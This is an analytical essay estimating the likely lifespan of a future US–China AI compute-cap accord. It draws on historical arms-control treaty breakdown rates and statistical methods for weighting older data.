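**Ageing.** Rodgers and Williams (2023), in *The Irreversibility Paradox*, studied six arms control arrangements and concluded that time works against any attempt to make limits permanent. Governments accept limits based on what they expect to need, and those expectations go out of date. They describe the INF Treaty as a product of its time, undone by Russian ambitions and a changed world more than by faults in its text. The CFE Treaty fits this pattern even better, since it balanced two alliances and one of them dissolved within a year of the signing. New START doesn't fit, because both governments had extended it only two years before Russia suspended it. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, another of the six cases, in under three years.

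**Technology.** *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that agreements weaken as technology changes a weapon's military value. Its examples include the Hague declarations of 1899, which banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not gas released from canisters. Germany used that loophole in the First World War. No US–Russian treaty failed so plainly because of an invention. The ABM Treaty was written to limit missile defences, and the INF Treaty banned the type of missile that Russia built. Technology had a smaller effect on the Open Skies Treaty, whose observation flights became easier to give up because commercial satellite images were available.

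Bush's reason for leaving the ABM Treaty was the missile programmes of North Korea and other countries outside it. China's missiles influenced the US decision to leave the INF Treaty, although China also had missiles of the banned ranges in the 1990s, when the United States was content to stay in. China explains little of the rest of the breakdown. The former Russian diplomat Boris Bondarev (2026), in *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration*, reports a growing belief in Washington that treaties with Russia alone matter less as China's arsenal grows. That helps to explain why New START had no successor, but Russia suspended the treaty because of Ukraine.

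The United States cited alleged breaches when it left the INF Treaty and Open Skies, but governments have often tolerated worse. Rodgers and Williams note that the Soviet Union ran an offensive biological weapons programme throughout its membership of the 1972 convention banning such weapons, as Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The United States stayed in, and they suggest that it had little reason to leave because it didn't want a large programme of its own. As with the ABM and INF treaties, whether Washington wanted the banned weapon seems to matter more than the breach.

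Bush and Trump made all three American exits. Republicans held the White House for 13 of the 25 years from January 2001 to New START's expiry, so three randomly timed exits would all fall under Republicans about one time in seven. Putin is a weaker explanation for the timing, because he has dominated Russian policy since 2000 and kept most of the treaties for years. Bondarev argues that the Kremlin now relies on nuclear threats for coercion, which would explain why it suspended New START during a war. He also attributes the ABM exit more to the American arms industry than to security, but offers no evidence. No president had personally signed the treaty he later left.

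One exit may have provoked the next, but that can't explain the first breakdown, and it fits the later ones only loosely. Bondarev thinks the ABM exit strengthened Moscow's suspicion that Washington wanted superiority. Rodgers and Williams point out that when New START was concluded, Russia declared that a build-up of American missile defences could justify leaving it. So Russia still held this grievance eight years after the ABM exit, but it wasn't the main reason Putin gave in 2023. The clearest case is Russia leaving Open Skies after the United States did, and the list already counts those two exits as one breakdown.

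A treaty's text stays the same while its risk of breakdown changes, so design alone can't explain why breakdowns began in 2002, though it might explain why some treaties outlast others. Budlong's master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), compared 29 agreements and counted those that lasted more than 24 years as long-lived. It coded four features as present or absent: a body for settling disputes, verification, a nuclear-armed member and a mechanism for transferring technology. Agreements were more likely to be long-lived if they had a nuclear-armed member and no technology transfer. Dispute bodies also seemed to help, and so, surprisingly, did a lack of verification.

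The results are hard to use in a forecast. The ABM, INF and CFE treaties have the same combination of features as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is still in force. Budlong also treats an agreement with a successor as continuing, so SALT I counts as long-lived although it expired after five years. All seven exceptions to the pattern were agreements from 1997 or later, too recent to have lasted more than 24 years by 2021. Budlong acknowledges this and suggests that future work use a hazard model, which estimates the kind of yearly rate used here. The finding about verification may simply reflect that governments ask for inspections when they distrust each other.

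Rodgers and Williams conclude instead that flexible agreements, with exit clauses or end dates, last longer. Their reasoning is plausible, because a government that can adjust or leave an agreement is more likely to join and can cope with surprises. But all five broken treaties had exit clauses, and New START, which also had an end date, broke down at less than half the age the INF Treaty reached. Of their six cases, they consider only the biological weapons convention still in force and working fairly well. It has no verification, and it appealed to Washington mainly because it banned something Washington didn't want.

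### The interwar naval treaties

An earlier set of arms treaties collapsed in the 1930s. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and battlecruisers, then the measure of naval power. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted a ratio of 5:5:3 and agreed to scrap or cancel 66 ships (Maurer and Maurer, 2023, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*). The treaty had no inspections, but battleships are hard to hide.

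The limits suited all three governments at the time. In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, written for a think tank sceptical of arms control, Costlow (2022) writes that Britain was already cutting its navy on the assumption that no great war would come for ten years. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, privately wanted an excuse to drop a building programme Japan couldn't afford. Costlow concludes that treaties mostly record decisions governments have already made.

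The competition moved to ships the treaty didn't limit. It allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, and Japan built some of the best in the world. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog, the London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to more types of ship, but with a growing number of exceptions and clauses that let members build more if others did. Costlow sees a similar shift under New START, whose caps may have pushed Russia towards the missiles banned by the INF Treaty. The timing doesn't fit, because Rodgers and Williams put the first suspect Russian tests in 2008, two years before New START was signed.

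Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to abolish the ratios and that the other powers had refused its request to give notice jointly. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1934), regretted the decision but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. The treaty stayed in force until the end of 1936, the earliest date on which its text allowed a member to end it. Japan's notice was therefore close to a refusal to renew, although the treaty would have continued if Japan had not given notice.

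The Times of London called Japan's notice of withdrawal "universally foreseen", according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*, a New Zealand press report of the time. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931, and its navy resented the inferior ratio. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that leaving made sense for the navy as an institution, and that the failure lay in a political system that let the navy impose its view on the government. Maurer and Maurer put more weight on the United States, where the Depression had turned voters inward. Japanese admirals had feared in 1921 that they would lose a building race to the Americans, but by this time they doubted that the Americans would enter one.

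These accounts are compatible, and neither depends on the treaty's age or on cheating. The treaty was not quite 13 years old when the notice came, almost exactly the age of New START when Russia suspended it. Germany renounced its June 1935 naval agreement with Britain in April 1939, so a treaty can also break down in its first years when one party is preparing to overturn the existing order.

Two cases from the 1930s are weak evidence, partly because people remember them for failing. *Factors Affecting Arms Control, 1919-39* warns that the peculiarities of each case make general lessons risky. But the two cases do show that breakdowns have clustered before. The breakdown rate was high in the 1930s and low from 1972 to 1999, and it has been higher again since 2000, which doesn't look like a steady trend.

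### Rivalry instead of date

Treaties may break down when relations are hostile, whatever the decade. If so, the older treaties lasted because they were mostly in force during friendlier years. Only the ABM Treaty was in force during the most hostile part of the later Cold War, from the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 to Gorbachev taking power in March 1985. That period accounts for five of the 74 treaty-years before 2000. The rest come from the détente of the 1970s and the thaw after 1985.

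Adding those five to the 44 treaty-years since Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 gives 49 hostile treaty-years with three breakdowns, or 6.1% a year. The remaining 155 had two, or 1.3% a year. If hostility made no difference, the chance of at least three of the five breakdowns falling in hostile years would be about 10%. The chance is 11% if the recent hostile spell is counted from April 2007, when Putin threatened to stop implementing the CFE Treaty. Both are about the same as the 10% for the split at 2000, so the record can't show whether the date or the hostility matters more.

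Rivalry is a more plausible cause than the era, since a calendar year does nothing by itself, and it also fits the 1930s. The main difficulty for this explanation is that Bush left the ABM Treaty while seeking friendlier relations with Putin. The Cold War also shows that rivals can keep a treaty when each fears what the other would do without it. Maurer and Maurer make a similar point about 1921, when Japan and Britain accepted limits partly because they expected to lose an arms race with the United States. They think the present resembles the 1930s more than the years before the Washington conference, because neither Russia nor China now feels that pressure.

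### What each explanation implies for an accord signed in 2027

If treaties break down because they age, a 2027 accord would be fairly safe at first. The listed treaties spent a combined 56 years within a decade of signature, and none broke down in that time. A breakdown rate of 1.2% a year would give an even chance of seeing no breakdowns, and at that rate an accord has an 88% chance of lasting a decade. Evidence from older decades would then count as much as recent evidence for treaties of the same age. But AI changes much faster than missiles did, and a bargain like the one made in 1972, which took 30 years to go out of date, might now take only a few.

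The technology explanation is more worrying. CNAS points out that AI is mostly a civilian technology and that an observer can't see from outside what software a system runs. A government could also update the software after inspectors leave. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but CNAS says more efficient methods may reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. A cap that limits capability in 2027 could therefore limit it much less by 2030. This is a reason to set the accord's breakdown rate above that of the nuclear treaties in any decade, and changing the weight given to older decades would not make that adjustment.

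Cheating and treaty design aren't reasons to give recent decades more weight either. Accusations of cheating would probably be common under an accord that is hard to verify, and the Cold War cases are as useful as the recent ones for judging how governments respond. An exit clause or end date might make the accord easier to sign, as Rodgers and Williams suggest, but an end date would also add the risk of a lapse.

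If leaders matter most, an accord is most at risk when a government changes. An accord that Trump signed in 2027 would face a new American president in January 2029, so the forecast should depend on who might win the 2028 election. Republican doubts about formal treaties ended three of them, and recent decades would deserve more weight only if those doubts persist. The record of those decades is almost no help in predicting what China's leaders will do.

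The other explanations give some support for favouring recent decades. More countries can now disrupt an agreement between two powers, and AI is more widely available than long-range missiles, so an accord between the United States and China could fail because of a third country's programme. If one exit provokes the next, older decades would deserve much less weight in estimates for an accord between the United States and Russia. That argument is weaker for an accord with China, which belonged to none of the five broken treaties, though Chinese negotiators may still have noticed how often the United States has withdrawn.

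Worsening relations provide the strongest reason to give the recent breakdown extra weight, but only if relations between the signatories in the 2030s resemble those between Washington and Moscow since 2014. At the rate for hostile relations, 6.1% a year, the accord would have a 54% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 88% at the rate for friendlier relations, 1.3% a year. A forecaster who accepts this explanation should give the most weight to the years that resemble the ones ahead, which may not be the most recent. In a forecast of a hostile decade, the friendly years from 2002 to 2006 would then count for little, and the early 1980s and the 1930s would count for more.

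## Choosing how much weight the older decades get

The ten agreements had five breakdowns in the 130 treaty-years since 2000 and none in the 74 before. A forecaster who attributes this to a lasting change in governments should give more weight to the recent years. If they attribute it to rivalry, they should instead give more weight to the years when rivalry was closest to the level they expect in the future.

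### Recent years or similar years

The breakdown rate has probably risen, and economists have found that giving recent data more weight often improves forecasts of things that change over time. Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, tested this on 97 American economic series. They used past forecast errors to decide how fast to discount old data, and the forecasts did well.

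But an economic series adds an observation every month or quarter, while the treaty record contains five breakdowns in 53 years. A forecaster who drops the older decades gets a rate that depends on a handful of decisions, none of which China made.

Giraitis and colleagues also give the argument for putting more weight on similar years. If regimes recur, data from an earlier period of the present regime may be more relevant than newer data from a different one. Their example is monetary policy, but the point also applies to relations between great powers. An AI accord between rivals may have more in common with a treaty in 1983 than with one in 1997.

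Judging by similarity leaves a forecaster a lot of freedom. Someone who hopes an accord will last can call 1972 the closest match, while someone who expects it to fail can choose the 1930s. *Base rates and reference classes* (2021), a set of lecture notes on forecasting, cites as a warning an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning in 2016 after placing him in a class of candidates who by definition could never become president. The notes recommend using the simplest class available, or averaging over many.

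*Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* uses a weighted average of five reference classes to answer a related question, how long the United States and China would need to negotiate limits on AI training. It gives bilateral nuclear arms control only 10% of the weight. The estimate is 4.5 years, of which 1.9 come from a class with a 20% weight, the nuclear inspection agreements that richer countries made with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Stating the weights at least lets readers see which class affects the result most.

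### Is the contest with China a second Cold War?

Many writers on US–China relations take the Cold War as their model. The Hoover Institution's *Things Not Foreseen at Paris* calls the present "a new cold war" and looks for lessons in the détente of the 1970s. ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* recalls that Washington and Moscow went from the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis to arms control agreements in about ten years. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports that some American analysts who are hawkish on China but worried about AI argue that the United States made such agreements with the Soviet Union while the rivalry continued, and could do the same with China. If they are right, the years from 1972 to 1991 are a better guide to an AI accord than the 1990s, when Russia was weak and fairly friendly.

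Others doubt the parallel. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How to manage and de-risk an emerging Cold War II with China* (2024) uses the Cold War label but points out that the United States and China have very different histories and incompatible nuclear doctrines. Foreign Affairs' *Trump, Xi, and the Specter of 1914* sees little reason to expect a return to Cold War-style relations and finds a closer match in the decades before the First World War, when many great powers competed and economic interdependence was in question. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which opposes AI arms control with China, accepts the Soviet parallel but concludes from it that Beijing would cheat as Moscow did. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk supports part of that argument, but the ABM Treaty outlasted the radar, so cheating doesn't necessarily make a treaty short-lived.

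Accepting the parallel also leaves the breakdown rate uncertain. The years up to the end of the Soviet Union contain about 30 treaty-years and no breakdown. Even if the true rate were 5% a year, there would be a 22% chance of seeing no breakdown in 30 treaty-years. When a record contains no breakdowns, statisticians often add half of one to avoid a rate of zero. That gives a rate of 1.7% a year and an 85% chance of lasting ten years, but these estimates depend as much on the added half as on the record.

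Most of those 30 treaty-years also come from the friendlier parts of the Cold War. An AI accord would probably be signed during a thaw, as the 1972 agreements were, and would then have to survive whatever followed, which only the ABM Treaty had to do.

### Five weighting rules

**Equal weights.** Every treaty-year counts the same, which gives 2.4% a year. This is the best rule if the rate has never changed.

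**A hard cut-off.** The forecaster picks a year and ignores everything before it:

r = breakdowns since the cut-off / treaty-years since the cut-off

A fixed cut-off suits a rate that jumped once, at a known date. A forecaster can also let the cut-off move, for example by always using only the last ten years.

**A weight that halves.** A treaty-year or a breakdown from t years ago gets the weight

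2^(−t/h),

where h is the number of years over which the weight halves. With h = 20, the American exit from the ABM Treaty in 2002 counts as 0.44 of a breakdown and the suspension of New START in 2023 as 0.90. The rule suits a rate that drifts. Actuarial Review's *A Formula for Forgetting*, written for insurers who set prices from past claims, describes the extreme case. If the true figure wanders at random and each year's record measures it exactly, the latest year should get all the weight. The noisier each year's record is, the further back the weights should reach, and a record of five breakdowns is very noisy.

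An **era weight** counts the whole older period at a fixed fraction w. *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000) introduced a matching method for reusing old medical data. In one of its examples, 4 of 50 animals exposed to a chemical develop a tumour and none of the 50 unexposed animals do. Chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.12). If many earlier studies show that the tumour is extremely rare in that strain, the result becomes convincing, but the earlier studies may differ from the new one, so they should count for less.

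Their method, the power prior, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. The likelihood of d breakdowns in T treaty-years at rate r is r^d · exp(−rT), and raising the older period's likelihood to the power w multiplies both its breakdowns and its treaty-years by w. Combining the two periods gives

r^(d₂ + w·d₁) · exp(−r(T₂ + w·T₁)),

with 1 for the older period and 2 for the recent one. The expression is largest at the rate that the era-weight formula gives. With the figures from the list, that is

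r = 5 / (130.2 + 74.2w).

If the older decades get a weight of 1, an agreement has a 2.4% chance of ending each year and a 78% chance of lasting ten years. With a weight of 0.5, the chances are 3.0% and 74%, and with a weight of 0, they are 3.8% and 68%.

*Bayesian methods in clinical trials* caps the power at 1 because it generally makes no sense to count old data for more than current data. That reasoning holds for trials of the same drug. But a forecaster who gives more weight to years that resemble the period being forecast has no reason to accept the cap, and might count a treaty-year from 1983 for more than one from 2003.

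Different parts of the older period can also have different weights. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), a review of methods for clinical trials, describes power priors with a separate weight for each old source. Someone who thinks the contest with China resembles the Cold War but not the 1990s can give the 30 Cold War treaty-years full weight and the other 44 none. The rate is then 5 / 160, or 3.1%, and the chance of an accord lasting ten years is 73%. Reversing the weights gives 2.9% and 75%. Which older decades are the better match therefore makes almost no difference, as long as the recent years also count in full.

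**Partial pooling.** Each period has its own rate, but the forecaster assumes that the rates are related and pulls each one towards a common rate m. If the common rate counts as much as b treaty-years of evidence, the estimate for a period is

(d + b·m) / (T + b).

With m at 2.4% and b at 50, the recent rate falls from 3.8% to 3.5%, and the older rate rises from zero to 1.0%. A larger b means that periods differ less. Two periods are too few to show how much periods usually differ, so b is a judgment, just as w is. The forecast also depends on whether the 2030s are treated as a continuation of the recent period or as a new one. The best guess is 3.5% if they continue the recent period, and the common rate of 2.4% if they are a new period, no more like the 2010s than like the 1980s.

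| Rule | Yearly rate | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.4% | 78% |
| Era weight of 0.5 before 2000 | 3.0% | 74% |
| Half weight on the friendlier years, whenever they fell | 3.2% | 73% |
| Weight halves every 20 years | 3.4% | 71% |
| Partial pooling | 3.5% | 71% |
| Cut-off at 2000 | 3.8% | 68% |
| Weight halves every 10 years | 4.5% | 64% |
| Last ten years only | 8.6% | 42% |

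The third row uses the split between hostile and friendlier years from the comparison of explanations. Its weight is close to the era weight because 44 of the 49 hostile treaty-years are recent.

Apart from the last row, the forecasts differ by at most 14 points. The choice of treaties matters about as much. Without the two nuclear test treaties, era weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 give ten-year chances of 69%, 62% and 53%.

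### When old data help although the rate has changed

Discarding the older decades once the rate of breakdown has risen can make a forecast worse. The recent record is short, so a rate estimated from it alone may be well off by chance. Including the older decades makes the estimate steadier but pulls it towards a rate that no longer applies. How much weight they should get depends on which error is larger.

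Pooling all the treaty-years with equal weights can estimate the current rate slightly more accurately than using only the recent ones, even if the rate has almost quadrupled. Suppose the true rate was 1% a year before 2000 and has been 3.8% since. An estimate from the 130.2 recent treaty-years has no bias. Its variance, the average squared error from chance, is the rate divided by the treaty-years, 0.038 / 130.2, or 2.9 in squared percentage points. The pooled estimate is too low on average, because 74.2 of its 204.4 treaty-years are from before 2000. The bias is 74.2 / 204.4 of the 2.8-point gap between the rates, which is 1.0 point, or 1.0 when squared. The pooled estimate's variance is only 1.4 because it uses more treaty-years, so its total squared error is 2.4.

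The same comparison gives the best era weight. If the true rates are r₁ and r₂, the squared error for a weight w is

[w²(T₁²(r₂ − r₁)² + r₁T₁) + r₂T₂] / (T₂ + w·T₁)²,

which is smallest at

w = r₂ / (r₁ + T₁(r₂ − r₁)²),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Rates of 1% and 3.8% give a best weight of 0.56. The next table shows the typical error, the square root of the average squared error, for other possible rates.

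| True rate before 2000 | True rate since 2000 | Error with w = 0 | Error with w = 0.5 | Error with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.4 points | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 1% | 3.8% | 1.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 1% | 6% | 2.1 points | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 1% | 8% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 3.0 points |

A weight of one half is the best of the three or close to it in every row. Equal weights beat the recent years alone until the recent rate reaches about 5%. The calculation treats the recent breakdowns as independent, but several were linked. The recent record is therefore noisier than the calculation implies, and the older decades should get slightly more weight than calculated. The calculation also assumes the next decade will have the same rate as the recent period. If the rate might fall back, as exits from international organisations did after earlier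 peaks, the older years deserve still more weight.

This is a simple version of a result in economics. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that when the relationship being estimated has changed at some point, including some data from before the change can give better forecasts than the usual practice of using only data from after it. This is especially so if the change was small, if the data became noisier afterwards, or if little time has passed since. All of these conditions apply at least partly to treaties. The gap between the two rates is not large compared with the error in measuring them, and counts of events get noisier as their rate rises.

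Pesaran and Timmermann ran 5,000 simulations of each of several kinds of change. After a small change a quarter of the way through 100 observations, estimating the date of the change and dropping everything before it cut the squared error by 4%, compared with using all the data. Averaging forecasts from windows of many lengths cut it by 8%. After a large change halfway through, dropping the old data cut the error by 51%, and averaging cut it by 33%. The treaty record looks more like the small-change case.

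They also tried calculating the best mix of old and new data directly, as the formula for w does. In general this did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because the calculation depends on the size of the change, which their simulated forecasters had to estimate from the same few observations. The figure of 0.56 has the same weakness, since it would be exact only if the true rates were 1% and 3.8%, and nobody knows that they are.

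Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a best weight by another route. He scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For a single unknown rate, his formula is

w = 1 / (1 + 2T₁K),

where K measures how far one treaty-year under the old rate differs from one under the new. For counts of events, K = r₁ ln(r₁/r₂) + r₂ − r₁. Rates of 1% and 3.8% give K = 0.0147 and a weight of 0.32, which implies a breakdown rate of 3.3% and a 72% chance of lasting ten years. The formula is an approximation for large samples, so with less than one breakdown expected in the older period it is only a rough guide.

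Reznik also finds that the older record, however long, could never be worth more than 1 / (2K) recent treaty-years, about 34 in this case, so finding more old treaties would soon stop helping. He finds that if the older years all shared one rate, discounting all of them is better than keeping some at full weight and dropping the rest, which favours an era weight over a compromise cut-off such as 1985. Precision matters little, since using twice the best weight lowers the forecast probability of the actual outcome by only about 14% on average.

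### Can the record choose its own weight?

Some statisticians treat the weight as another unknown and estimate it instead of choosing it. The estimated weight should rise when the old and new data agree and fall when they conflict. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves that for a broad family of models, any discrepancy between the two datasets drives the weight to zero in large samples, but perfect agreement does not drive it to one.

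By contrast, the treaty record is too small to change the weight much. If every weight from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first, and the breakdown rate has the same starting distribution as in the test for a change after 2000, the five breakdowns lower the average weight only from 0.50 to 0.41.

Ibrahim and Chen advise running the analysis with several weights, including small and large ones, and never relying on a single choice. Their AIDS example, which uses an older trial of the drug AZT in 823 people to help interpret a newer one in 183, shows why. When the older trial counted for about 2% of its full weight, the range for the drug's effect ran from clear benefit to some harm. When it counted for about half, the range just excluded no effect.

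### Testing the rules on past decades

Another way to compare the rules is to apply each one to the record as it stood at some past date and check the forecast against what followed. Pesaran and Timmermann, and Giraitis and colleagues, choose their windows and discount rates this way. The next table shows the results for forecasts made at the start of 1990, 2000 and 2010. Each figure is a rule's breakdown rate multiplied by the actual number of treaty-years in the following decade. Every rule's count includes an extra half-breakdown because there had been no breakdowns before 2000.

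| Rule | Forecast for the 1990s | Forecast for the 2000s | Forecast for the 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Last ten years only | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Weight halves every 20 years | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Half weight on years more than ten years old | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Partial pooling of the last ten years with the whole record | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| **What happened** | **0** | **2** | **1** |

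Every weighting rule underestimated the number of breakdowns in the 2000s. In 2000 the whole record implied about 0.4 breakdowns over the next ten years, and two happened. At that rate, two or more would occur only about 7% of the time. No choice of weights could have fixed this, because the record contained no sign of the coming breakdowns to weight more heavily. News from outside the record, such as George W. Bush's campaign promise on the ABM Treaty, could have helped.

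Equal weights have the smallest total squared error over the three decades, and the ten-year window has about twice as much. This is weak evidence for equal weights, because much of the difference comes from the 1990s, where the forecast comes entirely from the added half-breakdown, which has the most effect on the shortest record. For the 2010s, the rules that discounted old data gradually did well. From the start of 2020 to February 2026, every rule would have forecast between 0.3 and 0.5 breakdowns, and there were two. Three and a half decades are too few to rank five rules, but they are evidence against relying on the last ten years alone.

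The Bank of England working paper *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (2010) distinguishes watching for a change and then reacting to it from using rules that always give recent data more weight. Watching for a change is nearly useless for treaties. Even if the breakdown rate had jumped to 3.8% in January 2000, a forecaster would have waited until June 2002 for the first breakdown and until December 2007 for the second, and two breakdowns would hardly have been enough to conclude that the rate had changed.

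### Common errors

Forecasters often count the same breakdowns twice. Suppose someone drops the older decades because of the events of 2019 to 2023, which raises their estimated breakdown rate from 3.0% to 3.8% a year. They then raise the rate by half because arms control is plainly in decline. That brings it to 5.8% a year and gives an accord a 56% chance of lasting ten years, down from 74% at the original 3.0%. But the decline consists largely of the breakdowns that already raised the rate to 3.8%. A further increase needs separate evidence, such as the difficulty of verifying limits on AI.

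Another mistake is to start the recent period at the first exit and include that exit in the count. Starting just before the ABM Treaty ended in June 2002 gives five breakdowns in 115 treaty-years, or 4.3% a year. Starting the day after gives four in the same 115 treaty-years, or 3.5%. The first calculation is an example of the sharpshooter fallacy, so anyone who starts at the ABM exit should leave it out of the count.

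A forecast based only on the last ten years also swings with the latest news. On the eve of Russia's suspension of New START in February 2023, the ten-year window contained two breakdowns, which implied a 63% chance that an agreement would last a decade. Two days later it contained three, and the chance was 50%. With equal weights, the same event moved the chance from 82% to 78%. Economic forecasts can behave the same way. According to Bank Underground's *Forecasting GDP in the presence of breaks* (2015), the best window for a simple forecast of growth shrank from about 15 years to three during the financial crisis. The best discount rate reduced the weight of older data so much that only the latest observation counted.

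An estimate based on a short window can fall as abruptly as it rises. The last of the five breakdowns will drop out of the ten-year window in February 2033. If the two test treaties survive until then and no other treaty joins them, the window will contain no breakdowns in 20 treaty-years, and a forecaster who relies on it would conclude that arms control treaties had become safe again.

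## Estimating how long an AI accord would last

The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI, so a forecaster first has to decide what kind of accord to forecast. An accord that sets up a channel for reporting accidents would face much less risk of breaking down than one that caps computing power.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The agreement was a statement of principle and covered only that one kind of decision.

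When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this with the Chinese text, which has "in November 2026" and keeps the term AI. Neither text sets a limit on AI. As Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

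The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details or timetable. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had also agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but does not mention military uses.

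None of this would qualify for the list of US–Russian agreements, which includes only binding texts that limit weapons or let the parties monitor them. The voluntary White House accord with American AI companies is domestic, so it belongs to a different class. Companies' compliance with earlier voluntary commitments to the White House was not encouraging, averaging 53% in an assessment cited by Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

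Researchers have drafted much stronger texts. *Article XV* is part of a draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. The treaty has no end date. It copies the "supreme interests" test from the nuclear treaties but requires 12 months' notice, twice what the ABM and INF treaties required. During those months the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. Even after leaving, it could face "protective actions" if it seemed to be working on superintelligence.

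The longer notice would change a forecast very little, since six extra months raise the chance of lasting ten years by about one percentage point at a breakdown rate of 3% a year. It also would not prevent suspension, which is how the INF, CFE and New START treaties first stopped working. The duty to give up the chips would matter more, because leaving the treaty would no longer free a government to race ahead, but that is also a good reason to doubt that either government would sign it.

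### Fixing the question

This forecast assumes that the United States and China sign a written accord in mid-2027 that has no end date and caps the computing power either may use to train an AI system. The accord counts as a success at five or ten years if it has taken effect and neither government has suspended it or completed a withdrawal. Secret cheating does not count as failure, but an announced suspension does, even if lawyers dispute it.

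Washington and Beijing would probably need longer than this to negotiate such a cap. The forecaster who averaged five reference classes to get 4.5 years then cut the estimate to about four, with a 90% range of two to eight, judging that frightened leaders would move faster. An accord signed in 2027 would therefore more likely be a limited agreement, such as a fuller version of the incident channel. The forecast is for a cap because that is the harder case and most proposals are for one.

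The starting point is the record of the ten US–Russian agreements, with the three era weights already worked out.

| Weight on the years before 2000 | Yearly breakdown rate | Chance of lasting five years | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 88% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 86% | 74% |
| 0 | 3.8% | 83% | 68% |

The rest of the calculation uses the middle row because a weight of one half did well across a wide range of possible true rates.

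### Treaty or executive agreement

An American president can make an international agreement as a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate, or as an executive agreement, which rests on an ordinary act of Congress or on the president's own powers. Both are equally binding under international law. Nine of the ten agreements on the list were treaties, but an AI accord probably would not be, since few issues could win 67 senators in 2027.

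Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares how long treaties and executive agreements last. For all 7,966 agreements in the State Department's annual list of treaties in force that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, Nyarko recorded the year each one dropped off the list. Only 5% were treaties. About a fifth of the agreements had ended by the close of the study, or roughly 1.2% a year.

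Nyarko then estimated the risk of ending for each kind, holding constant the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate. He reports a 0.15 chance that a typical treaty ends within the period and a 0.5 chance for a typical executive agreement. These look like cumulative hazards, meaning the yearly rates added up, rather than probabilities. Converted with the survival formula, they give chances of 14% and 39%, which match the 0.14 and 0.4 he gives for his survival curves. On either reading, treaties last much longer. Spread over about 30 years, the hazards come to roughly 0.5% a year for treaties and 1.7% for executive agreements, a ratio of 3.3.

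There are several reasons not to multiply the accord's breakdown rate by 3.3:

- An agreement that expired or gave way to a new one counts as ended. START I is in the data as an agreement that went out of force, although neither side broke it.
- Nyarko's "typical agreement" is a defence agreement with Mexico, and only 1% of the defence agreements are treaties, so the data contain few treaties that resemble an accord between rivals.
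- The form may be a symptom. Nyarko argues that presidents take on the trouble of a Senate vote when they mean to keep a promise. He found a slightly larger gap when the president's party was weak in the Senate, though he calls this evidence preliminary. A president who avoids the Senate in 2027 because the votes are missing might be just as committed as one who had them.

Other scholars expected the opposite result. Hathaway, whom Nyarko cites, argued that treaties are the weaker promise because a president can withdraw from one without Congress, whereas leaving an agreement that Congress approved should require its consent. The arms control record supports part of her argument, because Bush and Trump withdrew from three Senate-approved treaties without asking the Senate. Nyarko could not separate agreements that Congress had authorised from those a president made alone. But when he excluded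 the shortest-lived tenth of executive agreements, a larger share than presidents are thought to make alone, treaties still lasted longer.

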